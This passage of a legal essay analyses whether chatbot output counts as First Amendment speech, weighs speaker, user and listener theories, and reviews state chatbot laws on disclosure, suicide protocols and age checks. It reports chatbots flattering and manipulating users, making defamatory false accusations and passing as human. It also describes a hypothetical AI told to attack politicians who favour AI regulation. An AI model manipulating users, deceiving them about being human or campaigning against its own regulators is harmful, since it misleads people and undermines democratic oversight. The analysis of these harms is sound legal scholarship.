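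Arguing that a model is computer code does not help the company much. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court applied only intermediate scrutiny to an export rule aimed at what the code does. Atkinson and colleagues add that a model's contents come from training and are not written deliberately by programmers, as code is.

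### Disowning the words and claiming them

Google tells users on the help page for its office software that Gemini's suggestions "don't represent Google's views" and that nobody should attribute them to Google. Atkinson and colleagues see a contradiction between such disclaimers and a free speech defence. A company that calls a limit on output unconstitutional has to argue that the output is speech. They reason that if the model cannot be the speaker, the speech must be the company's. Yet no large AI developer has claimed its model's output as its own speech.

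A company can avoid the contradiction by claiming to be an editor instead of a speaker. Newspapers often publish letters they disagree with but can still object if the government tells them which letters to print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to publish replies from candidates they had criticised. A company can therefore disclaim the views in an answer and claim control over what the model generates without contradicting itself.

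An editor's role also brings legal responsibility, however, because a newspaper can be liable for a libel in a letter it prints. The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* came from outside the paper, and the Court protected the *Times* by requiring proof of actual malice, not by excusing it because someone else wrote the words. If Google claims an editor's rights over its AI search answers, it will find it harder to deny responsibility for a false accusation in one of them. The newspaper comparison does not support giving a company those rights without the responsibility, though a company might reasonably want that.

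### The user as author

Volokh and colleagues also treat a chatbot as a tool for the user's own speech, like a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public, partly because people can use the recording in what they later tell others. A ban on using a camera would burden the person holding it, even though the camera itself has no rights. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) warns that denying protection would remove human agency from this kind of communication. CDT and EFF give two examples of output they consider mainly the user's expression: a poem about trees and a polite email asking a neighbour to turn down the music.

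Salib disagrees. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. If he had asked a friend for the haiku, the mistake would have been the friend's, and he sees no reason to treat the model differently. More detailed instructions would narrow the range of possible poems, but the model would still supply the words. The US Copyright Office used similar reasoning in 2023 when it considered whether users could copyright AI-generated works.

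In Salib's view, the poem becomes the user's speech only when she reads it and decides to use it. A limit on what a model may generate would therefore not regulate her speech, because it would apply before she had adopted anything. This distinction is too simple, since she cannot publish a poem that the model was not allowed to write. Salib partly accounts for this by treating AI systems as tools for speech, like loudspeakers. The First Amendment still applies when the government restricts such tools, but under more lenient tests.

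CDT and EFF stretch authorship too far. Their brief discusses a journalist who was astonished in 2023 when Bing's chatbot seemed to reveal a secret desire to be free. They argue that his prompts had implicitly told the chatbot to play along, so the output reflected his own desire to create speech with that meaning, even though he had not noticed. But people usually know what they mean to say. By the same reasoning, a suicidal user could be the author of a reply that encourages him to die.

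### The user as listener

Volokh and colleagues consider the listener's right the strongest argument for protection, because it does not require identifying a speaker. AI output contains ideas and information that people use to make up their minds. On this view, a law that blocks that output must satisfy the First Amendment even if the machine has no rights and the company did not intend to express anything.

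*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the best precedent for the claim that speech can be protected even if its sender has no rights. Under a federal law, the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont challenged the requirement over his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck it down because it burdened Lamont's First Amendment rights, and did not decide whether a foreign government had any. Volokh and colleagues add that a ban on Machiavelli's works would violate his readers' rights even though he is dead.

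But people wrote both the *Peking Review* and *The Prince*. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* states that courts have never required human authorship. Atkinson and colleagues write that no binding American decision protects anything created without significant, intentional human involvement. Both statements can be true, because until recently courts had little reason to consider text without a human author.

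Atkinson and colleagues argue that a listener's right is weak or empty if nobody has spoken. A city can remove a rock from a park without violating a visitor's right to receive its message, even if the rock might teach her something profound about life. If information alone were enough to create the right, they warn, people could challenge rules about doorbells and smoke detectors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point about a falling tree, which does not become a speaker because someone hears it.

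A rock is a poor comparison for a chatbot that gives arguments for and against a tax, because a visitor supplies all of the rock's meaning. The chatbot's user receives sentences in a shared language, which she can check, reject or repeat to other voters. Smoke detectors are also a poor comparison, because rules about them rarely aim to suppress an idea. The government's aim matters to Sunstein, who argues that the state could not force a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, to answer "yes" when someone asks whether a particular viewpoint is correct. Atkinson and colleagues find this as absurd as restraining the speech of newborns. Such a law is unlikely, and a toy company did write the ball's answers, but the law would be objectionable mainly because the government would be using the toy to promote its opinions.

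Even if the listener's right applies, it may be weaker than a speaker's. Salib points out that the professors in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* lost even though the government had excluded Mandel for his political views. Sunstein attributes the loss to the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers that in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, the Court protected a foreign union organiser, who had rights of his own because he already lived in the United States. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists challenged California's ban on face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The prisoners had no right to such interviews, and the Court upheld the ban because the state had a substantial reason for it.

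These cases make Salib's theory plausible but do not establish it. Courts give the government unusual freedom in prisons and at the border, so cases from those settings are weak evidence of how courts would treat a chatbot on someone's phone. *Lamont* is also awkward for his theory, because the listener won even though the sender was foreign. Salib argues that the listener won because the law forced people to identify themselves as readers of communist material. That was part of the problem, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights.

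A right to receive information could also support regulation. Brown discusses the philosopher Marciel, who argues that citizens need accurate information to form their political views and need their fellow citizens to have it too. This argument could imply that the state should leave information providers alone, or that it should require them to present controversial issues fairly or stop chatbots from generating conspiracy theories. American courts are much more likely to accept the first conclusion, since *Tornillo* and *Moody* both limit the state's power to impose balance on private publishers.

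### A poem, an accusation and a refusal

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to write anything for same-sex weddings, and a woman there asks a chatbot for a poem to read at her sister's wedding to another woman. She wants fourteen lines that mention the lake where the couple met, but not God. This example is a variation on one that CDT and EFF give.

The user's claim as an author is strongest here because she chose the occasion, the form and the details. The company could object that the state is overriding its decision to serve all couples, though the company contributed nothing specific to this poem. Describing her only as a listener would be odd, since she will read the poem aloud. If Salib is right that she has not yet spoken, the state would face a more lenient test but would still need a legitimate reason, and hostility to same-sex weddings should not count as one. A theory of machine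 rights would also give the chatbot a complaint, but would add nothing the woman needs.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a list of local accountants, and it falsely adds that one of them was convicted of fraud. The man is not the author of that claim, because he did not ask for it, and as a listener he gains little from a false warning. If the chatbot were the speaker, the accountant would have to prove that it was at fault, and no court knows how to examine a chatbot's state of mind.

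If the company is the speaker or editor, the First Amendment would make the accountant's lawsuit harder but not impossible. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output is likely protected but that the usual exceptions, such as defamation, still apply. An accountant who is not a public figure would generally have to prove that the company was negligent. If nobody spoke, a legislature might be able to make companies liable for false accusations even without negligence. But the accountant would then have to explain how a text that nobody communicated can be a defamatory statement, so he might do better to sue over a defective product.

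Finally, suppose a state orders every chatbot to refuse to criticise the governor. The listener's claim is strongest here, because voters would lose access to criticism they might want to consider. The company would also have a good claim if the state made it display a refusal message, because the government would be choosing the specific text. A user who wanted help writing to a newspaper about the governor could object as an author.

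The order is the hardest case for anyone who thinks chatbot output is not speech. EFF warns that without protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Bloomberg Government quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families suing AI companies, replying that chatbot output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. That may be true, but it does not explain why the government should be able to hide criticism from voters.

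A court could strike down the order without giving every output full protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, even though ink and paper are not speech. A court could also strike down the order under Salib's more lenient test, because protecting the governor from criticism is not a legitimate reason for a law. The order would be harder to challenge under Atkinson and colleagues' theory, which leaves voters with little or no right to assert.

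A court can apply different theories to different cases. The user's claim as an author fits the poem, her claim as a listener fits the refusal, and the company's claim fits the instructions its employees write. None of these claims is a good reason to shield the false accusation from an ordinary defamation suit. The choice of theory matters more for laws that restrict output in advance, as the table shows.

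| Theory | Who could challenge a limit on output | What follows for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is a speaker | Somebody acting for the model | Limits on output would face the same tests as limits on human speech, and courts would have to decide whether each copy is a separate speaker |
| The company is a speaker or editor | The developer | Rules that dictate viewpoints, training values or refusals would usually fail, while defamation suits could continue with proof of fault |
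| The user is the author | A user whose instructions shaped the text | Bans on content that users request would be hard to defend, while rules about unrequested output would be easier |
| The listener has a full right | Any user, or a company on users' behalf | Most limits based on topic or message would face strict scrutiny, whoever or whatever produced the text |
| The listener has a weaker right, as Salib argues | Any user, or a company on users' behalf | Safety limits would stand if the government had a genuine and legitimate reason, but censorship of its critics should fail |
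| Nobody speaks, as Atkinson and colleagues argue | Almost nobody | Legislatures could regulate output much like any other product, and the First Amendment might not stop an order to refuse criticism |

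## Does the record of harm justify withholding protection?

The dispute over who speaks through a chatbot turns on intent, authorship and the rights of listeners. A separate argument against protection turns on consequences:

1. AI speech products cause serious harm.
2. Protecting their output as speech would block effective remedies.
3. The output does little for the purposes that free speech serves.
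4. The state should therefore regulate the output, and courts should not give it rights.

Atkinson and colleagues rely most on the third premise. They take the purposes of free speech from three Supreme Court justices. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1919 that the best test of an idea is whether it wins acceptance in competition with others. Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that people need free speech to discover political truth, and Thurgood Marshall wrote in 1974 that the human spirit demands self-expression. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a language model has no beliefs to defend, investigates nothing and has no self to express.

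For the second premise, they quote the legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who warn that if AI output counts as speech, courts probably could not treat AI as a product or impose liability for harmful output, and that many consumer protections would also disappear.

Norton, in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), defends a milder, listener-centred view, in which the First Amendment protects speech mainly because it benefits the people who receive it. Machine output therefore deserves protection when it informs and enlightens them. For the same reason, the government may also regulate it to protect listeners from "coercion, deception, and discrimination", and Norton lists manipulation among the dangers too. Advertising law already works this way, since the state can ban misleading advertisements because they have no value to the buyer, while truthful ones keep some protection.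 Norton would therefore accept much of the first premise without concluding that all machine output should lose protection.

### Would the evidence satisfy the Supreme Court?

The leading case on harm from a new medium is the Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. It asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction of harm, which was based on competing psychological studies. The Court refused because the law restricted protected speech by its content. California therefore had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it, and any uncertainty counted against the state.

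The studies fell far short of proving that violent video games harm children. Nearly all of them showed only correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose research California mainly relied on, conceded that television violence had effects of about the same size, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even a picture of a gun. California restricted none of those, so the Court doubted that the state was really pursuing its stated goal.

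Some of the evidence on chatbots is much better than this. In Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments, people who received a chatbot's approval were less likely to apologise than those who received its criticism, and whether people apologise matters more than whether they choose "explode" or "explore".

But the same research would help a company's lawyers. Approval affected people's judgment just as much when it seemed to come from a human, and AI out-argued elite debaters only when it could write more than they did. A court following *Brown v. EMA* could ask why the state restricts chatbots but not flattering friends or fast-talking salespeople.

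| Harm | Best evidence of cause | Would it justify a content-based restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | A tribunal traced one airline customer's loss to a chatbot's wrong answer | Not a general ban on false answers, since lawsuits over particular losses restrict much less speech |
| Deception | In controlled tests, people often took models for humans | Possibly a narrow rule against claiming to be human, because the claim directly produces the false belief |
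| Manipulation | Randomised experiments tested flattery, pleas to stay and hidden incentives | Cause is well established, but most measured effects are small, brief or similar to those of human persuasion |
| Coercion | Nobody has documented a person giving in to a chatbot's threat | No, though the state can punish true threats without meeting this standard |
| Discrimination | Paired tests changed only a name, gender or dialect | Not for opinions; rules on hiring and care regulate decisions and usually avoid this standard |

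Deception comes closest to meeting the standard, though it supports only a narrow rule. The suicides and delusions are the gravest harms in the record, but a state would struggle to rely on them because the studies so far cannot establish cause. A ban on emotional conversation would also block the benefit found in the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot.

This standard is hard to meet for rare harms such as suicide, because a large enough trial may never be run, and a state that has to wait for one could never regulate. The Court accepted this kind of consequence when it acknowledged that violent games might be a real problem but said that government cannot solve every problem by restricting expression.

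The burden of proof in *Brown v. EMA* applies only to laws that target content. For content-neutral laws, the Court has let legislatures make reasonable predictions from incomplete evidence, so a limit on session length could be justified with weaker evidence than a ban on romantic role-play. In an individual lawsuit, a jury decides what probably happened to one person and does not need to know how chatbots affect everyone else.

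### Remedies that protection leaves in place

Manheim and Atik state the second premise too strongly. Books and newspapers are protected speech, yet their publishers pay damages for libel. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) argues that if the First Amendment covered chatbots, courts and regulators could still punish fraud, defamation and true threats, as they can when a person is the speaker.

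These exceptions do not cover every falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Four justices wrote that a factual statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. A legislature therefore could not simply outlaw hallucinations, although a person injured by one might still have a claim.

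Manipulation fits the traditional exceptions to speech protection least well. A guilt trip, for example, need not contain a false statement or a threat, and no traditional exception covers it. Protecting AI speech would therefore make the most difference for manipulation, which is also the harm with the best experimental evidence. A state could still act against some manipulation in other ways, such as by treating a seller's undisclosed payment to a chatbot company as a deceptive business practice.

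Protection would also make some preventive rules harder to defend. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a licensing system in which a regulator must approve a model before its release. If output is speech, a court may treat this as a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it happens, which courts rarely uphold. Required reports on harmful output might also count as compelled speech. A lawsuit may be little comfort to a family if an earlier safety test would have prevented the death, so this part of the second premise is persuasive.

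AI companies could still raise free speech defences if their models' output were denied protection. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 federal court ruling that temporarily blocked a California law on children's online privacy, on the ground that regulating the collection and use of data infringed technology companies' speech rights. AI companies could make the same argument about their data even if courts held that their models' answers were not speech.

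### What users do with the output

The third premise is wrong about where the value lies. A model may have no self to express, but its user does. Someone who uses it to draft a letter to a newspaper, find the best objections to a tax or understand a court ruling is doing what Holmes, Brandeis and Marshall wanted to protect. This is why Volokh and colleagues rest their case mainly on users' rights to listen and to speak.

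Atkinson and colleagues reply that people have no right to the best available tools. A machine gun might help a sculptor shape marble, they argue, but that does not give the sculptor a free speech right to one. They would protect what a user does with an answer, but not the production of the answer.

The comparison works for rules that apply whatever the tool is used to express, such as gun laws, which are not aimed at sculpture, or a limit on a data centre's electricity use. But a ban on AI answers about abortion would be aimed at what people can read and write about it, and users would have good reason to see it as a restriction on them. Atkinson and colleagues partly accept this. If a law restricts output in a way likely to affect what people later express, they would have courts apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, which is more protection than their main argument suggests.

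Some of their factual claims have also held up poorly. They wrote in 2025 that models cannot offer ideas beyond those in their training, but AI systems have since produced new mathematics. They also wrote that a model cannot persuade anyone, because it has no beliefs and any persuasion comes from the meaning the user supplies. Perhaps a model cannot intend to persuade, but people in controlled experiments changed their minds after talking to one, and some gave more money to charity.

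This shows a tension between the first and third premises. Evidence that chatbots manipulate people is also evidence that their output affects what people believe about politics, money and each other. The greater that influence, the harder it is to claim that the output is unrelated to the competition of ideas. A critic can resolve this by arguing that chatbots influence people in the wrong way, by exploiting weaknesses instead of giving reasons. That is a good objection to manipulative output, but it doesn't apply to other output, and Norton reaches roughly the same conclusion.

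One difficulty with Norton's theory is that listeners want different things. Norton's example is online trolls, who enjoy abuse because its targets hate it. Many users also prefer flattery, so a state that banned it for their sake would have to show that they mistake it for an honest opinion. The theory is also incomplete, because some victims, such as Suzanne Adams and the people whom chatbots defame, were not the chatbots' listeners.

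### Weighing costs against benefits

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow in American law, because the Supreme Court has rejected this way of deciding what the First Amendment protects.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Stevens* (2010) concerned a federal law that criminalized creating, selling or possessing depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress mainly had in mind "crush videos", in which people torture small animals to satisfy a sexual fetish. Prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold videos of dogfights, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. The government argued that a category of speech should lose protection if its costs to society outweigh its value.

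The Court called that proposal "startling and dangerous" because the First Amendment already reflects a judgment that limiting government does more good than harm, and legislators cannot revise that judgment whenever some speech seems worthless. The recognised exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, rest on historical tradition. The Court accepted that there may be others judges have not yet identified, but it found no tradition of banning depictions of animal cruelty, even though Americans had banned the cruelty since colonial times. A year later it applied the same reasoning to violent video games.

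The argument from harm is that chatbot output causes harm and has little value to weigh against it, so judges should withhold protection from the whole class. The Court rejected an argument of this form. Chatbot output is also a far broader class than videos of dogfights, since it includes help with homework and poems for weddings.

*Animal Porn and Constitution* (2010), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, calls the reasoning in *Stevens* circular. It argues that the Court uses a historical test for new exceptions but sometimes departs from it and does the balancing it claims to reject. The Court's treatment of child pornography shows why someone might think so. In 1982 the Court placed such images outside the First Amendment after discussing their harm and minimal value, but in *Stevens* it explained that the earlier decision had depended on the link between the images and the crime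 of making them. Cambridge University Press' *What Constitutional Protections Should Be Afforded to Speech Authored by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours having courts weigh social and legal values openly when they decide how to treat AI-authored speech. This would at least make judges explain their choices, but it would also let their view of a technology's worth decide whether the Constitution applies.

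Atkinson and colleagues have a better reply. *Stevens* prevents the government from denying speech First Amendment protection because of the harm it causes, but they argue that chatbot output was never speech, since nobody intends it. If they are right, protecting the output would extend the First Amendment to something new, and courts may reasonably ask whether that would do more harm than good. This reply depends entirely on the argument about intent, however. A judge who finds that the output is speech, or that listeners have a right to it, cannot then deny it protection because of the harm. The harm would then matter only as evidence for a particular restriction, under whatever level of scrutiny applies.

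### How chatbots differ from games and books

Supporters of regulation can answer that games and books are poor guides to chatbots. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against California's law in 2011 because he thought it too vague, but he wrote that the Court should not assume a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. The majority gave less weight to novelty. It recalled that critics had blamed dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books in turn for corrupting the young, and that a psychiatrist had told the Senate that Superman comics were especially harmful.

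Brandeis thought the remedy for bad speech was more speech, if there was time for discussion. Atkinson and colleagues object that he wrote when people had to craft every sentence themselves. In 2024, OpenAI said its models were producing 100 billion words a day. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical AI system instructed only to bring down politicians who favour regulating AI. It writes thousands of attack messages, tests which spread best and selects targets. Replying to each message would be hopeless. A limit on automated posting might help without restricting any viewpoint, but it would do nothing about private conversations, where the danger is that nobody else is there to disagree.

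**Personal tailoring.** California had argued that video games were special because the player controls the story. The Court replied that children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since 1969. But an author wrote every page of those books and an editor could check them all, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one user, perhaps one who has just described a plan to stop taking medication. The evidence on tailoring is mixed. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using personal information about the listener barely increased political persuasion. Better examples come from cases of delusion, in which the chatbot's reply takes up a belief the user supplied.

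A companion app can simulate intimacy by remembering a user's divorce or asking him why he is leaving so early. A novel can't do this, although the Court in *Brown v. EMA* quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that all good literature is interactive because it makes readers identify with the characters and share their joys and sufferings. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by comparing lonely people who use a companion app with others who read romantic fiction or play a game. If people became much more dependent on the app than on the books or games, that would answer one of the Court's main objections, that other media had the same effects.

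Libel law deters a newspaper partly because an editor fears losing a case, and most people avoid making threats because they could go to prison. Legal penalties don't deter a model in this way, which is mainly a reason to hold the company responsible for harm it could have prevented. Courts can do that without deciding that the model's output lacks protection.

These differences could help a state distinguish its evidence from the evidence in *Brown v. EMA*. They do not overcome *Stevens*, because the Court has held that harm alone cannot put speech outside the First Amendment, and this includes harm from a new medium.

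### Political control of answers

The most serious objection to withholding protection is that the state might then decide what chatbots tell people about politics. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* describes how the Trump administration promised to end federal censorship and then barred the Associated Press from press events because the agency would not use the government's preferred place name. The administration also began deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over online speech, and made arts funding depend on rejecting projects it considered to be promoting "gender ideology". A government willing to do this to reporters and artists would probably be tempted to control a system that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people.

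Protection gave the people affected by those actions grounds to challenge them, though it did not prevent any of them. In *Stevens*, the government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty. The Supreme Court replied that it would not uphold an unconstitutional law merely because officials promised to use it responsibly. As written, the law could have applied to a hunting magazine sold in Washington, D.C., where hunting is illegal.

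Atkinson and colleagues answer that output without speech rights would still have other legal protection. Developers could argue that a politically motivated government order was arbitrary or denied them due process. Atkinson and colleagues also rely on *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict even unprotected speech selectively because it dislikes the message. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applies this to machines, arguing that a state could restrict automated political targeting in general but could not ban it for Republicans and allow it for Democrats.

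Lessig's principle is attractive, and it would invalidate the order forbidding chatbots to criticise the governor. But *R.A.V.* concerned a burning cross that a person had used to express a message, so a court would have to extend the rule to output that, on Atkinson and colleagues' theory, expresses nothing. Due process is a weaker safeguard, because courts usually uphold economic regulation if there is any conceivable legitimate reason for it. Atkinson and colleagues themselves note that such a reason is easy to make up.

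A licensing law is a harder test than an open ban because it need not mention politics. An agency could delay approving a model whose answers are critical of the president and give the model's error rate as the reason. The company might suspect the real motive but have trouble proving it, and it might quietly change the model's answers to get its licence. Anyone who supports licensing should therefore want published criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court, whether or not the output counts as speech.

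Private power is also a concern. Atkinson and colleagues point out that if elected governments cannot regulate these systems, a handful of unelected technologists will decide what the systems may generate. Users can switch chatbots more easily than governments, but switching helps only if they notice a slant and have a real alternative. Requiring companies to disclose the political instructions they give their models would help users notice a slant, without letting the state write those instructions.

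### Choosing the legal category

In *Constructing AI Speech*, Kaminski and Jones (2024) argue that the law helps determine whether chatbot output is speech, whereas much of this debate assumes that judges only have to discover the answer. They describe how four areas of law construct the same technology differently. First Amendment law centers on speakers and speech, and is the only one of the four in which a system's lack of human intent is a problem. Content-moderation law deals with platforms and is meant to balance harm against free speech and innovation. Risk regulation treats AI as a complex system that may injure people, and consumer protection law deals with businesses and their customers. Kaminski and Jones want policymakers to start from the values they hope to serve rather than wait for technology to "disrupt" the law.

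Figueroa contrasts two rulings on Google's search results that show how much the choice can matter. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a US federal trial court treated Google's ranking of a website as an opinion, which free speech law protects. In 2014, the European Union's highest court treated search results as the processing of personal data, so a person could ask Google to remove certain links about him.

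"Product" is as much a legal construction as "speaker", and under the same approach, the choice between them would depend on their effects. If a companion app tells a lonely man that it is a real woman, a court applying consumer law can ask whether the claim would mislead a reasonable customer without deciding whether the app meant it. A risk regulator can likewise ask whether the company tested for such claims before release.

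This is good advice for legislators, but it helps judges less. The categories can apply at the same time, so a company facing a consumer protection claim can still raise the First Amendment as a defence. After *Stevens*, an American court may not reject that defence simply because calling the app a product would have better effects. A legislature can weaken the defence by regulating age checks, sales practices or safety testing rather than the ideas in the conversation.

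### Conclusions that do not depend on the theory

Several rules make sense whether or not AI output deserves protection. A company that lies about its own safety tests can be liable, because its employees made the statement. An employer cannot escape discrimination law by having a chatbot reject applicants. A person who uses a chatbot to defraud or threaten someone is as guilty as one who writes the message themselves.

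The victim of a specific false accusation should also have a remedy, whether for libel, negligence or a defective product, at least where the company was at fault. But an order to suppress criticism of the government should fail on every serious view, including Salib's more lenient test and Atkinson and colleagues' appeal to government neutrality.

A duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine probably belongs on the list too. Norton proposes one because listeners use the source of a message to judge its credibility, and the Supreme Court has often upheld similar requirements to disclose who pays for political campaigns. A company would find it hard to argue that its chatbot's being a machine is a controversial fact, or that customers are better off not knowing it.

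The theories differ on rules that restrict lawful conversation to prevent harm. TechFreedom considers a ban on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI to be content-based restrictions that would fail strict scrutiny. Atkinson and colleagues would give legislatures much more room to pass both. Norton's approach would require a closer look at whether the companions deceive or manipulate the teenagers who use them, and a state could then forbid those practices without banning the companions.

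## Laws on chatbot speech and whether they survive free speech review

A state that wants to protect teenagers from a manipulative companion chatbot can require a notice, check users' ages, forbid certain replies or ban the chatbot. Courts apply different constitutional tests to these options, so two laws with the same aim can have very different chances of surviving. Lyons expects strict scrutiny for limits on what a chatbot generates, and intermediate scrutiny for most rules on disclosure, privacy and age checks. The closest rulings so far concern social media and AI-generated images, so any forecast is partly guesswork.

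### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is "artificially generated and not human". When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours and suggest a break. New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires regular notices for users of all ages.

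Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader than SB 243, which exempts bots used only for customer service. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement would cover the airline chatbot that calls itself Daniel.

In the United States, a required notice is compelled speech, but the Supreme Court allows some notices under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A notice telling users that a chatbot is a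 machine seems purely factual and uncontroversial.

FIRE disagrees. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that the exception applies to speech that proposes a sale and cannot justify blanket labels on AI-generated expression. It cites *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they moderate content. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) adds that a warning on every chat would appear in many ordinary conversations where nobody needs one.

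Supporters can answer that a companion app's notice describes the product the company is selling, while the reporting law made companies discuss their policies on disputed subjects. This is a good defence of requiring a notice on a subscription app whose character users might mistake for a real woman in New York, but a weaker defence of a law that makes an artist label every AI-generated picture.

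How often the notice appears could also matter. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because California's detailed requirements could drown out the centres' own message. One sentence every three hours is unlikely to do that. The GUARD Act, a federal bill (introduced October 2025), proposed a reminder every 30 minutes, which would be harder to defend. A health warning would be riskier still, because companies can dispute the science. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that California already faces a lawsuit over its mental health warnings for social media.

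### Safety protocols for suicidal users

SB 243 also bars companies from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York also requires a referral, along with reasonable efforts at "detecting and addressing" such thoughts. In California, an injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Colorado passed its own chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in 2026. According to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the law covers suicide prevention, sexual content and parental controls for minors.

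A referral to a crisis line is factual and short, so it should be fairly easy to defend. The duty to prevent certain content is more vulnerable to challenge because it depends on the subject of the reply. Lyons expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on self-harm messages and probably strike them down. California's wording, read literally, could cover a scene in a tragedy or a discussion of why a poet killed herself.

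California could reply that it lets each operator write its own protocol, and that preventing suicide is as compelling an interest as a state can have. Courts might distinguish encouraging suicide from assisting it, as Minnesota's highest court did in 2014 in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consists of words. A protocol that stops a chatbot from giving suicide methods to someone who has described a plan would therefore be more likely to survive review than one that blocks the whole subject.

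A New York bill, S 5668, would go further and shut down some companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* objects to this as a mandated lockout. In practice, users who lose their companion after mentioning suicide may learn not to mention it.

### Age checks and limits for minors

As introduced, the GUARD Act would require companies to verify every user's age and would ban AI companions for minors. A Minnesota bill, SF 1857, would bar everyone under 18 from "recreational" chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a narrower federal proposal, which would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children.

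The House and Senate have advanced rival online child safety packages. The House passed its package by a large majority in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then approved four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless".

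The main precedent on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision on Texas's law for sexual websites. The Court reasoned that states may keep such material from children and need some way to tell children from adults, so the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied only intermediate scrutiny.

This reasoning fits an app that offers sexual role-play, but it fits a homework assistant or a platonic companion less well, because minors have a right to most of what these generate. Under the Court's ruling on violent video games, a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young.

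Lower courts may nevertheless be extending *Paxton*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a decision Masnick and Gellis attribute to moral panic in *Netchoice stories*. A federal judge in California has also refused to block a law that requires parents' consent before children receive algorithmic feeds. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge said algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech. If other judges agree, states will find it easier to regulate features that keep children chatting. A complete ban on companions would still be hard to defend, since it would block lawful speech to teenagers as well as harmful replies.

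FIRE objects that age checks end anonymous use for adults too. A person may not want to show a driving licence before asking about an illness or an unhappy marriage. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But opponents of bans can disagree about parental controls. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, gives the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case against another federal bill.

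Supporters answer that no safeguard for minors works unless the company can tell who is a minor. SB 243's extra duties apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives operators some reason not to find out. Colorado's SB 26-051 tries a compromise. Vivek explains that under it, a device's operating system will ask for a birth date or age once and pass only an age range to each app. This reveals much less than uploading an identity card to every chatbot company, but a child who sets up the device can lie about their age.

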